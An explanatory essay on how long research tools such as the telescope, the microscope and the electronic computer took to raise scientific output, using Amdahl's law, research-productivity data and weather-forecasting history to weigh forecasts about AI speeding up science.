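# How long new research tools take to raise scientific output, and what the record says about AI

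## What a lag is and how to measure it

A research tool is an instrument, technique or program that lets researchers observe, measure, make or compute something they could not before, or do it far more cheaply. Examples include telescopes, microscopes, electronic computers and DNA sequencing machines. Some tools led to discoveries within months, while others took a century or more to change the field that now relies on them.

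A Federal Reserve speech (2026) suggests that artificial intelligence (AI) may become an "invention in the method of invention", something that makes research itself more efficient, and puts personal computers in the same class. Some forecasts go much further. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expects what amounts to a "country of geniuses". EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* compares that vision with the economic evidence. Past research tools are an obvious check on such forecasts. They took effect slowly in some fields and quickly in others, and it is unclear whether they can be used to predict how fast AI will speed up science.

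### Five milestones

A lag is the time from a tool's first working version to a stated later milestone. Unless the milestone is named, the same figure can describe different things. Health researchers often repeat that a finding takes 17 years on average to reach clinical practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, traced the number to three studies that had each arrived at 17 by timing a different stretch of the process. One of the three had added up averages from other people's work, including an estimate of 6 to 13 years for a single stage. Using that full range, the total is 17 to 23 years. The choice of end point also affects the lag. In one study that Morris and colleagues reviewed, the time from the first published description of a medical intervention to its first use in humans ranged from 0 to 28 years, while the median time from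 the same description to a highly cited paper was 24 years.

Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, tried to fix this. They collected nearly 200 candidate markers and kept the 11 that had a clear date, helped to explain the delay and appeared in generally available records. They still gave no fixed definition for the last marker, the point at which a treatment becomes standard practice, because that point differs between treatments.

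Similar criteria, applied to research tools, suggest five milestones:

1. First working version: someone uses the tool to do what it is for. A patent or a proposal doesn't count.
2. First major finding: the first important discovery that depended on the tool, dated by its announcement.
3. Wide use: ordinary research groups, and not only the inventors, use the tool routinely. This has no natural date, so it needs a threshold, such as a share of laboratories or of published papers.
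4. Rise in field output: a countable measure of what a whole field produces in a year, such as solved protein structures or approved drugs, climbs above its earlier trend.
5. Practical product: people outside research use something that the tool made possible, such as a medicine or a weather forecast.

They need not come in that order. A tool can yield a product while the output of its field stays flat.

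AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, shows how much a lag depends on which output is measured. Its main paper came out in 2021, and its makers won a Nobel Prize in 2024. If the output is predicted protein shapes, the lag was close to zero. If it is new medicines, the lag has not ended yet. In his talk *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, points out that drug design has many experimental steps after the shape of the protein is known. He expects AlphaFold to help the discovery of cancer drugs, but not to improve it anything like tenfold.

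Lags also depend on how badly people want the result. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* examines why a vaccine might take 17 months instead of the usual figure of 17 years, and the first vaccines took even less time. So the average lag in past cases is weak evidence about the lag for a tool on which companies and governments are spending at an unusual rate.

### How much a whole project speeds up

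Part of the reason why a superb tool can leave the later milestones far off is plain arithmetic. Say a project takes one unit of time, and a tool makes a share p of the work k times faster. That share now takes p/k. The rest, 1 − p, takes as long as before. The overall speedup S, meaning how many times faster the whole project runs, is the old time divided by the new:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If a new instrument speeds up half of a 100-week project tenfold (p = 0.5, k = 10), that half shrinks from 50 weeks to 5. The other half still takes 50 weeks, so the project takes 55 weeks and the overall speedup is S = 1.82. However large k becomes, the project cannot take less than 50 weeks, so S cannot exceed 2. The steps that were not accelerated have become the bottleneck, meaning that they limit the pace of the whole project.

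| Share of work accelerated (p) | k = 2 | k = 10 | k unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 9.17 | 100 |

Doubling the speed of nine tenths of the work makes the whole 1.82 times as fast, the same gain as speeding up half of it tenfold. When a tool is already fast, using it for more of the work raises overall speed more than making it faster.

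The argument comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, opposed building large computers out of many processors working side by side. About 40% of the instructions in ordinary computing work were data housekeeping that had to run in sequence. He estimated that even if a special-purpose machine halved that share, the remaining housekeeping would cap the gain at five to seven times. The paper contains no equation; engineers later wrote the formula and named it Amdahl's law.

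Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the idea to research. He treats progress as an average of how well a team performs each task. If that average is the harmonic mean, in which the lowest values dominate, raising performance on half the tasks from 1 to infinity raises the average from 1 to 2, as in the formula. Jones cites estimates he made earlier with Mohammad Ahmadpoor for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, which put the median field close to the harmonic mean. That study varied the people on a team, not the machines, so it is indirect evidence about AI.

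The formula assumes a fixed list of steps, done one after another, in fixed amounts. Real research differs from this in several ways, most of which make S too low.

Researchers with a faster tool often take on a bigger problem. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories, for engineering problems in which 0.4 to 0.8% of the work was sequential. Amdahl's law gives roughly 110 to 200 for such problems. The reported speedups were higher because Sandia's users ran more detailed simulations in the same time instead of running the old problem faster. When running time stays fixed, the gain is (1 − p) + pk, where p is now the share of time spent on the accelerated step after the tool arrives. A laboratory that still splits its year evenly between a slow step and a step that has become ten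 times faster does 5.5 times as much work, compared with the 1.82 above. How many more discoveries it makes depends on how useful the extra measurements are. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out many-step tasks by themselves. More agents let people finish more routine problems in the same time, but the novel part of a task still depends on human thought.

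In Benjamin Jones's model, a laboratory with a fixed budget also shifts its spending towards the tasks that remain slow. If a third of the budget goes to tasks that machines perform, and those machines become infinitely productive, progress is 2.25 times as fast, compared with 1.5 times under the simple formula with p = 1/3.

A tool may also improve the slow steps indirectly, by helping researchers choose what to test. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, writes research productivity as the product of four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs, and testing. A tenfold gain at any stage therefore raises overall productivity tenfold. That is probably too generous for most laboratories, but unlike a formula about time, it reflects that a better shortlist means fewer failed experiments.

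p can change, so the ceiling of 2 holds only while the slow half stays slow. Amdahl himself remarked that designers had overcome each successive obstacle in the sequential computer, although it was hard to foresee how they would.

### The missing comparison

If a tool reaches every laboratory in a field and the field's output stays flat, the tool may have done little, or output might have fallen without it because the easy discoveries were gone. The output record alone can't show which explanation is right, because we can't observe the same field over the same decades without the tool.

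There is good evidence that discoveries get harder to make. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines research productivity as the growth rate of some output divided by the number of researchers working on it. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That growth, roughly 35% a year, held steady from 1971 to 2014. Bloom and colleagues estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing the research spending of the main chip firms and equipment makers by the wage of skilled workers. This number rose 18-fold while growth stayed the same, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. Other ways of counting the industry's spending put the fall between 8-fold and 26-fold. The published version (Bloom and colleagues, 2020) keeps the figure of 18.

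Chip designers got better tools in each of those decades, including the computers their own industry was making. Bloom and colleagues note that useful ideas from other fields would appear in their data as a rise in research productivity. The 18-fold fall therefore already includes the effect of such help, and nobody knows how large it would have been without modern design software.

A rough calculation shows that growth can stay flat even when a new tool makes researchers much more productive. Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity in the US economy as a whole halves about every 13 years. Suppose that decline continues while a tool that doubles what each researcher achieves spreads through the laboratories over 13 years, and the number of researchers stays constant. Growth would be about the same at the end as at the beginning.

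Benjamin Jones observes that statistical software is vastly faster than calculation by hand, and that telescopes and microscopes extend human sight almost without limit, yet neither economics nor astronomy nor medicine seems to have sped up tenfold as a result. He takes this as a sign of strong bottlenecks. He may be right, but rising research difficulty could explain the same pattern, and he concedes that it is hard to know how to measure progress in economics. Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, raises this possibility for the whole economy in a set of slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), where he suggests that electricity, semiconductors and the internet may have kept growth from slowing.

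Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an earlier draft, objects to this yardstick. It argues that chips had become some 32 million times denser since the early 1970s, so the next doubling added vastly more transistors than the first and should not be expected to take the same number of people. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", and Bloom and colleagues partly concede it, saying that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The objection is weaker for medicine, where they did not use growth rates. Each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, and with just over one in 2006. But the same series had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so difficulty does not increase steadily in every field.

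Researchers can partly get around the problem by comparing laboratories that adopted a tool early with those that adopted it late, or by asking whether any older method could have produced a particular discovery. A first major finding must pass the second test by definition, which makes it a sounder milestone than a rise in field output, though a less important one.

### Level and growth

A new tool can raise output in two ways. It may raise the level once, after which the field grows at its old rate from a higher base, or it may raise the growth rate, so that the gain keeps widening.

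Consider a field that solves 100 problems a year and grows by 5% a year. One tool immediately doubles its output but leaves growth at 5%, while another leaves output at 100 at first but raises growth to 10%. After ten years, the field would solve 326 problems a year with the first tool and 259 with the second. The second would catch up after about 15 years and lead to twice as much output after 30. Real tools spread gradually, which makes the two effects harder to tell apart. If the doubling took ten years to spread, the field would grow by about 12.5% a year for that decade and then return to 5%. Someone who measured growth halfway through could mistake the temporary rise for a lasting one.

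In a model that fits the findings of Bloom and colleagues, the growth rate of a technology equals α × A^(−β) × R, where A is the level the technology has reached, R is research effort, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. In the long run, growth equals the growth rate of research effort divided by β, regardless of the size of the effort. A sudden, permanent tenfold increase in R therefore speeds up progress only temporarily, but it leaves A higher than it would otherwise have been by a factor of 10^(1/β). With their β estimate of 3.4 for the US economy, that is about a doubling, spread over decades. With their estimate of 0.2 for computer chips, it is a factor of 100,000, or some 33 years of Moore's law.

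US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years and is now some 18 to 20 times what it was in 1870. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones on the inventions of that period, many of which automated some research work through better scientific equipment. These inventions apparently raised the level of income without changing its long-run growth rate.

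An AI that kept getting better at research would instead act, in the equation, like a research workforce that grows faster every year, and growth would stay higher for as long as the improvement lasted. In his essay with the same title as the slides, Charles Jones calls such an acceleration distinctly possible if machines take over the vast majority of the tasks that now hold the rest back.

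## The telescope and the light microscope, 1608 to the 1880s

A Dutch spectacle-maker demonstrated a telescope in 1608, and astronomers made their first major finding with the instrument within 17 months. Naturalists were looking at insects through a microscope by the mid-1620s, but biologists took more than two centuries to establish that all living things consist of cells and that particular bacteria cause particular diseases.

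Field output is hard to count for these centuries, so the lags below end at particular findings.

| Tool and first documented use | Later finding | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Telescope, 1608 | Moons of Jupiter (Galileo, 1610) | 17 months |
| Telescope, 1608 | Distance to a star (Bessel, 1838) | 230 years |
| Microscope, about 1625 | Cells in cork (Hooke, 1665) | 40 years |
| Microscope, about 1625 | Bacteria (Leeuwenhoek, 1676) | about 50 years |
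| Microscope, about 1625 | Cell theory (Schleiden and Schwann, 1838 to 1839) | about 215 years |
| Microscope, about 1625 | Proof that a bacterium causes a disease (Koch, 1876) | about 250 years |

### Jupiter's moons and the distance to a star

On 2 October 1608 Hans Lipperhey of Middelburg showed his telescope to the Dutch government to seek a patent. Jacob Metius of Alkmaar applied for one a few weeks later. News of the device spread across Europe, and Galileo built a better version in 1609. He first saw moons beside Jupiter on 7 January 1610 and published *Sidereus Nuncius* ("Starry Messenger") on 13 March. It described four moons circling Jupiter, mountains on our own Moon and hundreds of stars invisible to the naked eye.

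The discovery of four moons around Jupiter mattered at once because astronomers were already arguing about whether the Earth moves. One objection was that a moving Earth would leave its Moon behind, but Jupiter clearly moved and kept its moons. Anyone with a comparable telescope could check this on the next clear night.

If the Earth circles the Sun, a nearby star should shift back and forth each year against more distant stars. Half of that shift is the star's parallax. The star's distance in parsecs (one parsec is 3.26 light-years) is 1 divided by its parallax in seconds of arc, and a second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree. Astronomers knew from the start what to look for, but they failed many times, as *The History of Astrometry* (2012) notes, because the angles are so small. The modern parallax of 61 Cygni, the star that finally gave a reliable result, is 0.287 seconds, which is the width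 of a two-centimetre coin 14 kilometres away. Seen from the Earth, the outermost of Galileo's moons appears up to some two thousand times that angle from Jupiter. More magnification doesn't help much by itself, because it also enlarges the shimmer of the air and the trembling of the mounting.

Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel, at the Königsberg Observatory in Prussia, used a heliometer built by Joseph Fraunhofer, the leading telescope maker of the time. Its front lens was cut into two halves that slid along the cut, each forming its own image of the sky. Bessel turned a screw until 61 Cygni in one image lay on top of a reference star in the other, then read the angle between the stars from the screw. Because the stars were close together in the sky, most disturbances moved both of them together and had little effect on the measured angle.

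According to *The First Stellar Parallaxes Revisited* (2020), Bessel chose 61 Cygni because he could observe it all year and because it moves unusually fast across the sky, which suggested that it was close. He measured it about 100 times against each of two reference stars and used least squares, a method for finding the curve that best fits scattered measurements. In 1838 he announced a parallax of 0.314 ± 0.020 arcseconds, which puts the star about 10 light-years away. The modern figure is 11.4. He also thought he had detected that one reference star was nearer than the other, but satellite measurements give the two almost the same parallax, so he had reached the limit of his instrument.

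Two other astronomers published parallaxes at about the same time, and *Astrometric accuracy during the past 2000 years* (2017) compares their results with modern ones. Wilhelm Struve, using a large Fraunhofer telescope at Dorpat, measured 0.125 arcseconds for the star Vega from 17 observations in 1836, close to the modern 0.129. His final value, 0.262, was about twice the modern one. Thomas Henderson had observed Alpha Centauri from the Cape of Good Hope in 1832 and 1833 but published only after Bessel. His value was 1.26 arcseconds, against a modern 0.742, so his error was nearly five times what he had claimed.

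Three measurements of stellar parallax within a few years, after two centuries of failure, suggest that earlier attempts had lacked precision. Telescope makers had got rid of colour fringes by 1760, so clear lenses alone weren't enough. Measuring parallax also depended on complementary inventions, meaning other tools, skills or data without which the first tool yields little. Bessel's were the divided lens with its fine screw, least squares (which Legendre published in 1805) and earlier records of star positions, which showed which stars were moving fast.

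### What the first microscopists saw

The light microscope has no agreed starting date. *From Animaculum to single molecules* credits Hans and Zacharias Janssen with a tube of lenses around 1590, but nobody published observations made with it. According to *A Short History of Plant Light Microscopy*, the earliest documented use was probably Federico Cesi and Francesco Stelluti's study of a bee and a beetle in the 1620s, with an instrument that Galileo had built.

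Robert Hooke's *Micrographia* (1665) made the microscope famous. It contained large engravings of fleas, mites and flies' eyes, and described a slice of cork made up of small boxes, which Hooke called cells. Hooke mostly used a compound microscope, with one lens near the specimen and another near the eye. Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, a linen merchant in Delft, used a single tiny lens in a metal plate.

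*The unseen world* (Lane, 2015) describes how the Royal Society in London confirmed Leeuwenhoek's report of microscopic life. In a letter of October 1676, he told the Society about tiny animals in water, some so small that 100 in a row would not span a grain of coarse sand. His later figures for the size of the sand grain imply that these were under 3 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), the size of bacteria. The Society asked the botanist Nehemiah Grew to repeat the observation, but he failed. Hooke then failed twice before he succeeded in 1677, using water in which pepper had soaked, and showed the animals to the assembled fellows. Verification took about a year and needed Hooke, who had written the standard book on the microscope.

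The Royal Society elected Leeuwenhoek a fellow in 1680, but Lane writes that biologists forgot most of his discoveries and had to make them again 150 years later.

### Colour fringes and false globules

The traditional explanation for the gap is that the lenses were bad. Bracegirdle (1977), in *J. J. Lister and the Establishment of Histology*, describes the faults of a simple lens. Glass bends blue light more than red, so the colours focus at different distances and leave fringes around edges (chromatic aberration). Rays through the rim focus closer than rays through the middle, which blurs the image (spherical aberration). Coma, a related fault, smears points into comet shapes. These faults all worsen in stronger lenses, and in a compound microscope the second lens magnifies the errors of the first. Makers could block the rim by placing a small aperture over the lens, but this made the image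 dimmer and less detailed.

Telescope makers had corrected colour by joining two kinds of glass, crown and flint, which spread the colours by different amounts. Microscope lenses were far harder to correct this way because they are much smaller. François Beeldsnijder made an achromatic (colour-corrected) one in about 1791, but it could not separate details less than 10 micrometres apart, more than the width of a red blood cell. In 1824 the physicist Augustin Fresnel found that the newest achromatic lenses were no better than older, uncorrected ones at magnifications above 200.

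Some researchers avoided the microscope as a result. Xavier Bichat, who made tissues the basis of the study of disease around 1800, distrusted it and relied on dissection and chemical tests. Others believed what they saw through it, including Henri Milne-Edwards, who reported in 1823 that all animal tissues consisted of globules 1/300 of a millimetre across. Bracegirdle attributes this result entirely to poor lenses.

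Before Joseph Jackson Lister, microscope makers had mostly worked by trial and error. Lister was a wine merchant, and his 1830 paper to the Royal Society, *On Some Properties in Achromatic Object-Glasses*, described the microscope as an "occasional object of my leisure". He had discovered that a lens made of crown and flint glass has two positions, called aplanatic foci, at which spherical aberration almost vanishes. If the specimen sits at one of them, the lens forms a clean image at the other. Lister placed a second lens so that this image fell on one of its own aplanatic foci. The second lens then magnified the image further without adding new distortion, so makers could build up high power from a series of weak lenses.

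Better lenses brought results quickly. In 1827 Lister and the physician Thomas Hodgkin described muscle as fibres rather than globules, and found that human red blood cells have no central nucleus. Matthias Schleiden argued in 1838 that plants consist of cells, and Theodor Schwann extended this to animals in 1839. By 1840 serious researchers could easily buy good microscopes. There is a strong case that the old lenses had held back the study of animal tissue. Plant cells have thick walls, which Hooke could see in cork even with a poor instrument, but animal cells have no walls, and faulty lenses added false detail to the image.

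### Leeuwenhoek's lenses and his secret

The same explanation doesn't work for bacteria, because people had already seen them. The best physical evidence for this comes from *The microscopes of Antoni van Leeuwenhoek* (van Zuylen, 1981), a study of the nine instruments then known to survive of the more than 500 he made. The strongest, now in Utrecht, magnifies 266 times and separates details 1.35 micrometres apart. The microscopist Brian J. Ford later photographed specimens through a Leeuwenhoek microscope in Utrecht and resolved details less than 1 micrometre apart.

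A rough calculation puts those figures in context. The finest detail that a perfect lens can show is about

d = λ / (2 × NA)

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. The Utrecht lens has an NA of 0.37, so in green light (0.55 micrometres) its limit would be 0.74 micrometres if its shape were perfect. The one front lens that survives with Lister's microscope of 1826 has an NA of 0.16 and a limit of 1.7. Bracegirdle thinks that a stronger lens belonging to the set has disappeared, so this isn't a fair contest. Still, Leeuwenhoek had resolution fit for bacteria a century and a half before Lister.

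Ball, in *Early Microscopes Offered Sharp Vision*, reports Ford's view that clumsy modern reconstructions have given early microscopes a bad reputation, and that with the right lighting and focus their images are startlingly clear. Catherine Wilson, a historian of microscopy, thinks this makes good sense. Ford also believes that Hooke drew what he saw, but when Foland (2014), in *The Body through the Lens*, tested old microscopes in Oxford, none produced images as clear as Hooke's engravings.

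The Utrecht lens was also exceptional. Van Zuylen could give the resolution of only some of the other surviving microscopes, and those could separate details of 2 to 4 micrometres. In 1740, Henry Baker tested the set Leeuwenhoek had left to the Royal Society and found only one that magnified as much as 200 times. Good lenses existed, but few people would ever have looked through one.

Leeuwenhoek never published how he made his lenses or lit his specimens. In a letter to Leibniz, he dismissed the idea of a school for lens grinders because "not one man in a thousand" was capable of such study. But others could make strong lenses without his help. Hooke published a way to melt thin glass thread into small beads in 1665, and an improved version in 1678. *Antoni van Leeuwenhoek 1723–2023* reports that neutron scans show that the Utrecht lens, Leeuwenhoek's best surviving one, is flame-worked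 glass, made much as Hooke described.

Comfort probably mattered more. Hooke admitted that a single lens gave a clearer image than his compound microscope, without the disturbing colours, but he found it "offensive to my eye" and gave it up. Others kept using single lenses, so Lane goes too far in thinking that later generations inherited the preference for compound instruments and single-lens microscopes fell into oblivion. Ratcliff and Generali (2007), in *Writing the history of "microscopy" in the twenty-first century*, point out that scholars made bead lenses from the 1670s until the end of the eighteenth century, and Foland finds that many anatomists preferred single lenses. Robert Brown was still using them in the 1820s when he discovered Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in water.

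### Reasons to look

By the early 1690s Hooke was complaining that everyone except Leeuwenhoek used the microscope only for amusement. If the instruments were adequate, people must have lost interest for some other reason, and several historians have looked for that reason in what the first microscopists hoped to find.

*The fabric of life* (Fournier, 1996) links the microscope's rise and decline to the mechanical philosophy, the view that nature works through the shapes and motions of small particles. Hooke, Leeuwenhoek and others expected to see this machinery. As Foland summarises the argument, the more they searched, the less of it they found, and physiologists turned to studying the body as a system of fluids, which did not require a microscope. Wilson's *The Invisible World* (1995) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Once microscopists had mapped the main organs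 and tissues of plants and animals, there seemed to be nothing more to do. The images showed muscle fibres but not how a muscle works.

In *The quest for the invisible*, Ratcliff (2009) searched libraries and 100 journals of the period, built a database of some 2,900 titles, and concluded that serious microscopy never stopped. Instead, naturalists moved to seeds and insects, which others could see too. They did so because craftsmen made each microscope individually, two people could not look through it at the same time, and a report of something at the edge of visibility might be impossible to repeat. Naturalists returned to smaller creatures in the 1740s, after Abraham Trembley had studied a freshwater polyp and disclosed his methods in full.

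Ratcliff and Generali report that the Italian physician Antonio Vallisneri did not believe in sperm cells until 1713, when a British traveller lent him a pocket microscope. Jutta Schickore, another historian in the same volume, doubts that "amusement" and "science" are useful categories for this period, since a maker who sold microscopes to amateurs might also do research on insect eyes.

I think Ratcliff's evidence is good on how widely people used microscopes in the eighteenth century, but weaker on the lag. Doctors still did not learn from microscopes what causes infectious disease. In the 1780s the Russian doctor Daniel Samoilowits reported seeing small creatures in plague victims. Foland could see a relative of the plague bacterium through the same type of microscope. But Samoilowits wasn't sure that his creatures caused the plague, and his report changed neither theory nor treatment.

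Foland attributes this to the lack of a germ theory. No one had a worked-out theory, but the basic idea was old. Girolamo Fracastoro proposed in 1546 that invisible particles spread disease, and Athanasius Kircher claimed in 1658 to have seen worms in the swellings of plague victims. Doctors who accepted the idea gave the same advice as those who blamed bad air, which was to ventilate rooms and avoid foul smells. They also had no way to test the idea, because finding a creature in a sick body doesn't show whether it caused the illness or arrived afterwards.

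### Stains, cultures and Koch

Better lenses could not settle that question, and for some specimens they could not even make the cause visible. Most cells and bacteria are nearly transparent. In the 1820s microscopists pulled apart or squashed fresh, unstained tissue until it was thin enough to see through. When Bracegirdle put modern stained slides under Lister's microscope, the pictures were remarkably good, so Hodgkin and Lister had been limited partly by how their specimens were prepared. Later in the century researchers learned to harden tissue, cut it into thin, even slices and colour it with dyes that cling to some structures more than others. Many of these dyes were synthetic colours, which the new chemical industry produced from the late 1850s.

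Microscopes also became more uniform, so two laboratories could expect to see the same thing. Carl Zeiss's workshop in Jena had built about 1,000 microscopes by 1866, when Zeiss hired the physicist Ernst Abbe. According to *The History and Innovations of Blood Vessel Anastomosis*, Abbe's calculations made accurate, standardised lenses possible.

The other missing technique was a way of growing bacteria outside the body. In 1860 Louis Pasteur described the first medium that favoured their growth, according to *Principles of microbiome research*. In 1876 Robert Koch, then a country doctor in Prussia, took rod-shaped bacteria from animals with anthrax, grew them through several generations in fluid from the eyes of cattle, watched them form spores, and gave mice the disease with what he had grown. Because the bacteria had multiplied many times outside the original animal, it was unlikely that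 anything else in its blood had caused the disease.

Tuberculosis was harder to study because its bacterium takes up ordinary dyes poorly, and Koch needed a special staining procedure to see it. He then grew it on solidified blood serum, infected guinea pigs with it and announced the result in 1882. His earlier work on anthrax came 200 years after Leeuwenhoek's letter but only 16 years after Pasteur's medium.

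## The electronic computer and weather forecasting, 1950 to today

The electronic computer is the earlier research tool that most resembles AI. It is used in many sciences, it does work that people used to do in their heads or on paper, and its price for a given amount of work has fallen for decades. In most fields nobody can say how much it raised output. Weather forecasting is the exception, because forecasters can compare every forecast with the weather that followed, and they have kept records of the results.

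The lags were also far shorter than the microscope's. Engineers completed ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, in 1945. Meteorologists made their first forecasts with it in 1950, and American forecasters had useful computer forecasts by 1958.

### How a numerical forecast works

A numerical forecast starts from the present state of the air, uses the laws of physics to calculate its state a little later, and repeats this step until it reaches the time being forecast. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) traces the idea to the American meteorologist Cleveland Abbe and the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes, just after 1900.

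A computer can't follow the air everywhere, so the forecaster lays a grid over the map and stores the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity at each point. Equations give the rate at which each quantity is changing, using the values at neighbouring points. Suppose the temperature is 10°C at one point and 8°C at the next, 100 km to the west, and the wind blows from the west at 36 km an hour. Colder air is arriving, so the temperature falls by 36 × 2/100 = 0.72°C an hour. After a one-hour time step the program sets the point to 9.28°C, does the same for every other point and quantity, and starts again from the new values. Real models add the effects of pressure, the Earth's rotation, sunlight and condensation. The grid can't represent clouds and gusts smaller than its spacing, so the model estimates their average effect.

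The time step has an upper limit, roughly

Δt ≤ Δx / c

where Δx is the distance between grid points and c is the speed of the fastest wave that the equations allow. With longer steps, small errors grow until they swamp the forecast. Halving the grid spacing therefore means four times as many points across the map and twice as many steps, or eight times the work.

The British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson tried calculating the weather by hand during the First World War. According to *The History of Numerical Weather Prediction*, from the US weather agency NOAA, he needed six weeks to compute a six-hour change in pressure at one place, and the result was completely unrealistic. He estimated that 64,000 people calculating together could keep pace with the weather.

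### Four forecasts on ENIAC

The mathematician John von Neumann saw weather as a worthy test for fast computers, and recruited the meteorologist Jule Charney to lead a project at Princeton. Charney's main contribution, made before the project used a computer, was to derive simpler equations that left out gravity waves. These waves, which the full equations allow, travel at about 300 metres a second and hardly matter for the weather. With grid points 600 km apart, they would have limited each time step to about half an hour.

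The team used an even simpler version, which followed a single level of the atmosphere, about 5 km up, and assumed that each parcel of air keeps the same value of ζ + f as it moves. Here ζ is the air's spin relative to the ground, and f is the spin it has from the Earth's rotation. Most meteorologists thought this model too crude for real forecasts.

Five meteorologists arrived at the army laboratory in Aberdeen, Maryland, on 5 March 1950 to compute weather forecasts on ENIAC, and worked for 33 days and nights with only brief breaks (Lynch 2008, *The ENIAC Forecasts*). Their grid had 19 by 16 points, some 500 to 740 km apart. ENIAC could hold only about ten numbers in its working memory, so each time step needed 14 rounds of punching or handling cards.

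The resulting paper, by Charney, Fjørtoft and von Neumann (1950), covers four 24-hour forecasts. Each took about 24 hours to compute, so the team could only just keep up with the weather. The four forecasts needed about a million multiplications and divisions and 100,000 punch cards, and handling the cards took much of the time. The team guessed that practice alone would halve the time. Two years later, Princeton's own computer made the same forecast in five minutes.

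The forecasts varied in quality. The one for 5 January 1949 was "uniformly poor": it moved a storm over the United States too slowly and distorted its shape. Those for 30 and 31 January correctly predicted several large changes over North America and Europe. Lynch ran all four forecasts again with a modern reconstruction of the weather of 1949 and compared them with persistence, the forecast that nothing will change. Persistence had smaller errors in three of the four cases, though twice only narrowly. On a score for the slopes of the pressure field, which determine the wind, the computer forecasts were clearly better in three cases and about level in the other. ENIAC had shown that the method could work, but its forecasts were not good enough to replace the existing method.

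### From a demonstration to a usable forecast

Routine forecasts followed within five years. The Swedish weather service, SMHI, says the first operational computer forecast was made in 1954 on BESK, a Swedish-built computer. The US Weather Bureau, Air Force and Navy set up a joint unit the same year, and The Weather Guys' *When did computer-based weather forecasts begin?* (2020) dates the unit's first operational forecasts to 6 May 1955.

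NOAA's *Our History* calls the unit's early forecasts "very disappointing and not usable by forecasters". The unit had chosen a three-level model, which was more realistic than the single-level one but performed worse. Useful forecasts came in 1958, after the unit went back to one level, improved its numerical methods, covered more of the hemisphere and switched to a faster computer. It also stopped relying on people to draw the starting map. Charney and colleagues had complained in 1950 that the analysts who drew those maps paid more attention to the wind's direction than its speed.

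A useful service began eight years after the first forecast, and much of the delay came from steps other than the computing itself. NOAA credits the routine of running the bad model twice a day with exposing its faults quickly. The simple equation went on giving useful guidance for almost a decade.

### One more day each decade

Forecasters score a weather model on the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. They correlate the forecast departures from the normal height for the place and season with the actual departures. A correlation above 60% counts as useful and one above 80% as highly accurate. By this measure, Bauer and colleagues found that forecasts for 3 to 10 days ahead had gained about one day per decade over some 40 years, so that a six-day forecast in 2015 was as good as a five-day forecast in 2005. When European governments founded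 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) in the 1970s, useful ten-day forecasts were only a distant hope. *Weather and Climate Forecasting*, from the World Meteorological Organization, dates that achievement to February 2010.

The obvious cause is computing power, which grew about tenfold every five years from the 1980s, or a hundredfold for each extra day of range. Under the eightfold rule, using all of that growth for a finer grid would have shrunk the spacing by a factor of only 4.6 per decade. Forecasters also used it for better physics, such as the treatment of clouds and rain, and for ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different starting states that show how far to trust the result.

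A second cause is better knowledge of the starting state, because small errors in it grow as the forecast runs. If errors double every two days, forecasting one day further ahead with the same accuracy means cutting the starting error by 29%. This requires more observations and a better way of combining them with the previous forecast. Suppose the last forecast puts the temperature at 10°C with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a weather station reads 12°C with a typical error of 1 degree. Weighting each by the inverse of its squared error gives 11.6°C, with a typical error of 0.9 degrees, smaller than either. Modern centres do this for the whole globe at once, and look for the starting state whose evolution over several hours best fits all the observations.

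ECMWF introduced that method, known as 4D-Var, in 1997, after more than ten years of development. The southern hemisphere is mostly ocean and has few weather stations, and its forecasts had long been worse than those for the north. After 1999 the gap almost closed. Forecasts for both hemispheres used the same computers and the same physics, so the comparison is unusually good evidence of the effect of satellites and of better methods for using their data. Satellite data had been available since before the 1980s, but forecasters needed 4D-Var to make full use of them.

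Dividing the rest of the gain between the causes is much harder. Bauer and colleagues point out that better physics makes the model agree more closely with observations, so it can use more of them, which improves the forecast again. NOAA's history describes gains in skill as directly proportional to advances in computing and modelling, but computing and modelling advanced together, so we can't tell from this which mattered more.

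### Models trained on past weather

In 2015 Bauer and colleagues expected the next advances to come from global grids about 1 km apart. They estimated that future forecasting would need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as it did then, and they worried about the cost of the electricity. In 2022 a program with no equations of motion outperformed the best physics model on most measures.

That program is GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (*GraphCast*, 2022) trained it on 39 years of weather data (1979 to 2017). It takes in the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead, then uses its own prediction as input for the next step. Training adjusted the network's 36.7 million parameters to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and what had happened, and took about four weeks on 32 specialised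 chips. GraphCast then makes a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one chip, while ECMWF's best single forecast takes about an hour on a supercomputer, though on a finer grid.

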